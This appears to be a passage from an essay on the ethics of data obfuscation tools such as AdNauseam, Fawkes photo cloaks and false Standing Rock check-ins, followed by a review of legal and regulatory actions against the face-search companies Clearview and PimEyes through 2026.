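Giving false data to government registers is even riskier. *Privacy's Trust Gap* (Richards and Hartzog, 2017), two law professors' review of Brunton and Nissenbaum's book, mentions an organised effort by non-Muslims to sign up for the registry of Muslims that Donald Trump considered during his candidacy. Signing up would have added noise to the list and shown solidarity. But a materially false statement to a US federal agency can be a crime, so people who lied about their religion on an official form would have risked far more than people who picked the wrong town on Facebook.

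### Users and bystanders

AdNauseam can make its users easier to recognise. Members of the Privacy Guides forum say it gives a browser a very distinct fingerprint, a combination of features that identifies the browser without a cookie. They offer no measurements, but the reasoning is sound, since few browsers request the address behind every ad and ignore the reply. If one browser in 5,000 does this, a tracker that knows a visitor is in a town with 50,000 browsers can narrow the search to ten. Howe and Nissenbaum's exposure tests counted the outside parties contacted, so they didn't measure how unusual the browser looks.

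Platforms can also punish users. Waze closes accounts, and Google's ban on AdNauseam cut people off from their stored ads. Fawkes's designers suggest using Sybil accounts, which conflict with Facebook's long-standing rule that people use one account in the name they go by.

A photo cloak costs advertisers nothing, but the errors it causes can harm strangers such as Bob, whom the police may investigate in Alice's place. It can also harm Alice, because the target Fawkes picks for her is a real person. If a street camera records that person and the gallery has no photos of them, the closest stored face may be Alice's, with her name attached.

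An investigator who compares the two pictures should see that they show different people, because the cloak barely changes how Alice looks to a human. That check protects Alice and Bob only if the investigator is careful, and US police have made several wrongful arrests after mistaken face matches. Cloak users are probably too few to add much to such errors.

Other people may rely on the data that obfuscators spoil. Drivers avoided an empty Berlin street, and people looking for news from Standing Rock had to scroll past false check-ins. Selinger (2015), in *Internet Privacy*, quotes the writer David Brin, who cites a Vernor Vinge novel in which a group hides its members' activities by filling the internet with machine-generated rubbish. The internet then becomes useless to everybody as a source of information. Brin also expects that powerful people would use such methods better than ordinary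 people.

Selinger answers that volunteers can write free, open tools, so that ordinary people don't have to buy software that spies on them. He addresses who benefits, but not the damage to shared information, which depends on where the false data goes. An ad network's click records are private, and nobody uses them to find a safe road or a missing relative. Check-ins and traffic reports are public, so Brin's objection is much stronger against false locations than against false clicks.

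### Brunton and Nissenbaum's test

In their summary of the test, Howe and Nissenbaum ask whether the aim is laudable and whether there are other ways to achieve it with fewer drawbacks. The aim matters because anybody can use the method. Richards and Hartzog mention police who broadcast false signals to set off drivers' radar detectors. Selinger recalls the Twitter bots of 2011, which flooded Russian protesters' hashtags so that people had trouble discussing the parliamentary elections. The bots worked much like the Standing Rock check-ins, but they were meant to drown out protesters rather than protect them.

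| | Cloaked selfies against Clearview | AdNauseam's clicks | Standing Rock check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep strangers from learning who is in a photo | Spoil ad profiles and protest against tracking | Hide protesters from the police and support them |
| People the false data misleads | The company and its clients | Ad networks and advertisers | Police, and friends who don't know the plan |
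| Bystanders who pay | Strangers who become the closest match | Advertisers, and websites that lose their accounts | People looking for real news from the camps |
| Possible cheaper means | A private account | An ordinary blocker | An open message of support |

All three aims are defensible. Howe and Nissenbaum argue that ad tracking happens in secret and against most users' wishes, and that constant surveillance violates the principles of a liberal democracy. A reader who thinks targeted ads are harmless won't accept this, and the test offers no way to settle the disagreement.

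Critics usually object first that obfuscation is dishonest, and Howe and Nissenbaum admit that, like fraud, it involves a form of lying. The cloak is the mildest case, since friends see Alice's real face and the false data reaches only software that copied her photo without her permission. People who secretly take data have little claim to accurate data. An advertiser has a better claim, particularly if it had no part in the tracking. The check-ins misled the most people, because participants made a false public statement and explained it only in private or to friends.

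The charge of waste is weaker. If each page that AdNauseam requests contained 100 kilobytes of text, 200 clicks a day would use 20 megabytes, less than a minute of high-definition video. Howe and Nissenbaum call the complaint ironic, given how much bandwidth advertisers and trackers use, and they deny that trying to escape profiling is a waste. But an ordinary ad blocker also helps people escape profiling, and it saves bandwidth. Computing a cloak or posting a check-in uses little besides the user's time.

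Free riding means using a service while other people bear its cost. AdNauseam users who hide ads can be accused of it, because they still read websites supported by other readers' attention and data. Howe and Nissenbaum reply that public money built much of the internet. This is true, but that money doesn't pay a news site's reporters. Their better reply is that the accusation assumes trackers are entitled to people's data. A reader may owe a website a look at its ads, but hardly a record of what she reads elsewhere. Hiding ads is optional in AdNauseam, so users who think they owe websites that look can leave the ads visible.

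Selinger thinks the charge of free riding would become irrelevant if the tools were easy enough for everyone to use. That would address the unfairness between users, but it leaves open who would pay for the websites. The check-ins involved no free riding, because people far away gave cover to the protesters without gaining any themselves.

Brunton and Nissenbaum hold that polluting a data set is wrong only if ethics requires the data to be accurate. Clearview's gallery is a hard case for this rule because Alice owes the company nothing, but Bob needs the search to be accurate once the police use it to choose suspects. The ethical case for accuracy is weaker for an ad network's profiles. For a list of check-ins, it is weak on an ordinary day but strong during a flood, when rescuers may use the list to find people.

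### Could something cheaper do the same job?

The second question is harder to answer, and Howe and Nissenbaum admit that they can't say with certainty how the harm AdNauseam does compares with that of its alternatives. They point out that their critics have no good evidence that blockers harm the web's economy either. But the test is meant for toolmakers, so the responsibility for providing evidence falls first on them.

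AdNauseam is a poor way to protect one person. Howe and Nissenbaum's own measurements favoured uBlock Origin, which doesn't make advertisers pay for false clicks. Their better argument is that false clicks protect people who have never installed such a tool, which no blocker can do. That benefit would justify a modest cost to advertisers, but nobody has shown that the clicks make other people's profiles less accurate or ad networks less intrusive.

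Whether a cloak is justified depends on the user. Clearview's programs don't get past passwords, so someone who shares pictures only with friends can use a private account and put no strangers at risk. An estate agent or a freelance journalist may need a public photo to find work, and for them a cloak that works would be easy to defend.

Protesters could have hidden more easily by not checking in than by relying on other people's false check-ins. Supporters could have posted honest messages, which would have misled nobody, but a million of those might not have made the news. Sacred Stone Camp's approval counts heavily in the tactic's favour because the people at the camp were the most likely to suffer from the false data, whereas the advertisers who pay for AdNauseam's clicks haven't agreed to them.

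### Should people have to protect themselves?

Richards and Hartzog worry less about any single tool than about making self-defence the model for privacy. Companies already tell people to protect themselves by reading policies and adjusting settings. Richards and Hartzog argue that this "empowerment" moves the risk onto individuals, who then get the blame when they choose badly. Obfuscation leaves that arrangement in place and gives people one more thing to manage.

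Richards and Hartzog add that the weakest people can't use obfuscation alone. They need programmers to write the tools and other people to take part, so they have to trust somebody while they spread distrust elsewhere. A person who misunderstands how a tool works may also expose herself more than before. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues similarly warned that cloaks give users a false sense of security. Richards and Hartzog expect the rich and powerful to win in the end if they are willing to spend enough.

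Richards and Hartzog's other main concern is that false data harms relationships people need. Patients who lied to their doctors would get worse treatment, and lenders couldn't judge risk if everyone invented an income. A Facebook user who fills a profile with false life events may confuse advertisers but also makes the profile useless to friends. Richards and Hartzog therefore call obfuscation "second-best" privacy. They think the best kind comes from laws that make companies honest about how they use data, discreet with it, careful to protect it and loyal to the people it describes.

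Much of this is persuasive for a search engine or social network that people use every day, but less so for a face search company. Alice has no account with Clearview and gets nothing from it, so a cloak doesn't destroy any trust between them. Richards and Hartzog accept this kind of exception. They say obfuscation matters most against data brokers, intelligence agencies and others who have no relationship with the people they watch, and that for vulnerable people with no options left it is "far better than resignation".

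Brunton and Nissenbaum don't offer obfuscation as a replacement for law. They expect legislation to settle these questions eventually, but think that corporations and government itself are slowing it down. Richards and Hartzog fear that self-help will distract people from campaigning for better laws, but offer no evidence that it does. Nissenbaum is a counterexample, since she defends obfuscation and, according to Selinger, her theory of privacy directly informs the US Federal Trade Commission's approach.

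Selinger doesn't object to people protecting themselves, but he points to methods that are less ethically murky than sabotage. People can write on sites that search engines don't index, use a pseudonym, misspell a name on purpose, or send a screenshot of a story instead of the link. These methods work better for words than for faces, because misspelling a name doesn't stop a system from analyzing the photo beside it. Selinger would also support a legal "right not to be computed".

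### What the law has done about face search

Face search is a good test of the confidence in the law that Richards and Hartzog expressed in 2017. The New York Times made Clearview widely known in January 2020, and by December 2026 regulators and courts on two continents had been dealing with the company for more than five years.

| Place | What happened | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Settlement with the ACLU, 2022 | Private parties may have access only if Clearview follows state law, state and local police have none for five years, and residents can opt out |
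| United States | Appeals court set aside a class settlement, July 2026 | No payment, and no new limits on searches by the government |
| Canada | Courts in three provinces sided with privacy commissioners, 2026 | No Canadian clients since 2020, but a dispute over the photos |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine and enforcement notice, 2022 | Under appeal |
| European Union | Fines of about €100 million | Clearview has not paid |
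| Hamburg (PimEyes) | Regulator considered the service illegal and closed the case | None |

The clearest success is in Illinois, where a 2008 law on biometric data lets people sue companies themselves. According to a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (FindLaw), Clearview's customers once included private companies that wanted to identify people in camera footage. Since the ACLU settlement at the latest, its customers have been only government agencies and their contractors. Shops can no longer buy a search, which is a larger change than any cloak has achieved. The settlement also barred Clearview for five years from giving anyone in Illinois, including state and local police, access to its database, but it left federal agencies and police in other states free to search.

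The separate class settlement would have given people in Clearview's database the equivalent of a 23 percent stake in the company, worth about $52 million in January 2024. The mediator had reported that Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment. If 50 million people had shared the money equally, each would have received about a dollar before lawyers' fees. The settlement put no new limits on Clearview's business, and the people in its database would have profited if the company grew.

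The judges accepted the stake and the lack of limits, but they rejected the settlement because Illinois residents would have received ten shares each and people in most other states only one, and nobody from those other states had represented them in the negotiations. The parties can now negotiate again or go to trial.

Lawsuits in Illinois have also become less threatening. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that each person can now recover damages only once, rather than for every scan, even in cases that were pending when the state changed the law. At $1,000 a violation, someone scanned 100 times could have sought $100,000 under the old reading and can now seek $1,000.

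Clearview left the Canadian market in July 2020 during an investigation by four privacy commissioners, who later told it to stop collecting Canadians' faces and delete those it had. The company replied that this was impossible, according to Canadian Lawyer, and argued that provincial law didn't apply to an American company with no Canadian customers. It has lost that argument repeatedly. The British Columbia Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal in February 2026, as Energeticcity.ca's *Clearview AI loses B.C. appeal of findings over facial recognition privacy breaches* (2026) reports, and the Court of Quebec also ruled against it that year.

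The Alberta Court of Appeal followed with its own ruling against Clearview on 4 December. According to *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law* (Mach, 2026), one of the court's reasons was that Clearview had built a business that couldn't avoid collecting Albertans' faces. The company's inability to exclude Canadians therefore helped bring it under Canadian law. The ruling means Clearview must obey an order, but it doesn't delete any photos, and the company has no Canadian business left to lose.

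The British case depends on a similar question. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the regulator had no power over Clearview, a higher tribunal reversed that decision in 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the company's challenge in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains that the company loses if the judges find that it monitors people's behaviour itself. Burt reports that Clearview denies doing so. The company also argues that work for foreign police falls outside British data protection law. The charity Privacy International answers that only governments can claim that sort of immunity, not the private companies that serve them.

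EU regulators have the strongest law on paper but have collected the least. When the Dutch authority fined Clearview in 2024 and threatened up to €5.1 million more, the company's chief lawyer replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that EU law didn't apply, according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. Executives may find a criminal case harder to ignore than a fine, but prosecutors first have to accept the complaint, as The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) notes.

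Anyone with a photo can use PimEyes, and regulators have done even less about it. Someone complained to the Hamburg data protection authority in July 2020. noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* reports that the authority considers the service illegal but won't take effective action because the company seems to be in Dubai. The authority closed the case after more than five years. kantorkel's *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (2026) reports that noyb sued the authority on 30 April 2026 with the support of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association.

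### People whom the law does not yet protect

This record supports parts of both arguments. Law has taken away customers that no cloak could have, and it did so for everyone, including people who have never heard of Fawkes. But it has not emptied Clearview's gallery, and it has done little about the US government, the customer many people fear most. Cushing wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that the immigration agency ICE was still spending money on Clearview.

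Regulation is little immediate help to a migrant in a state that gives her no right to opt out. Her aim is laudable by almost any standard and she has few alternatives, so even a tool that sometimes put a stranger among the search results could pass Brunton and Nissenbaum's test. A private account would still be safer for new photos, but neither that nor a cloak will remove the uncloaked pictures that Clearview has already copied. A court order to delete them would, if the court could make the company comply.
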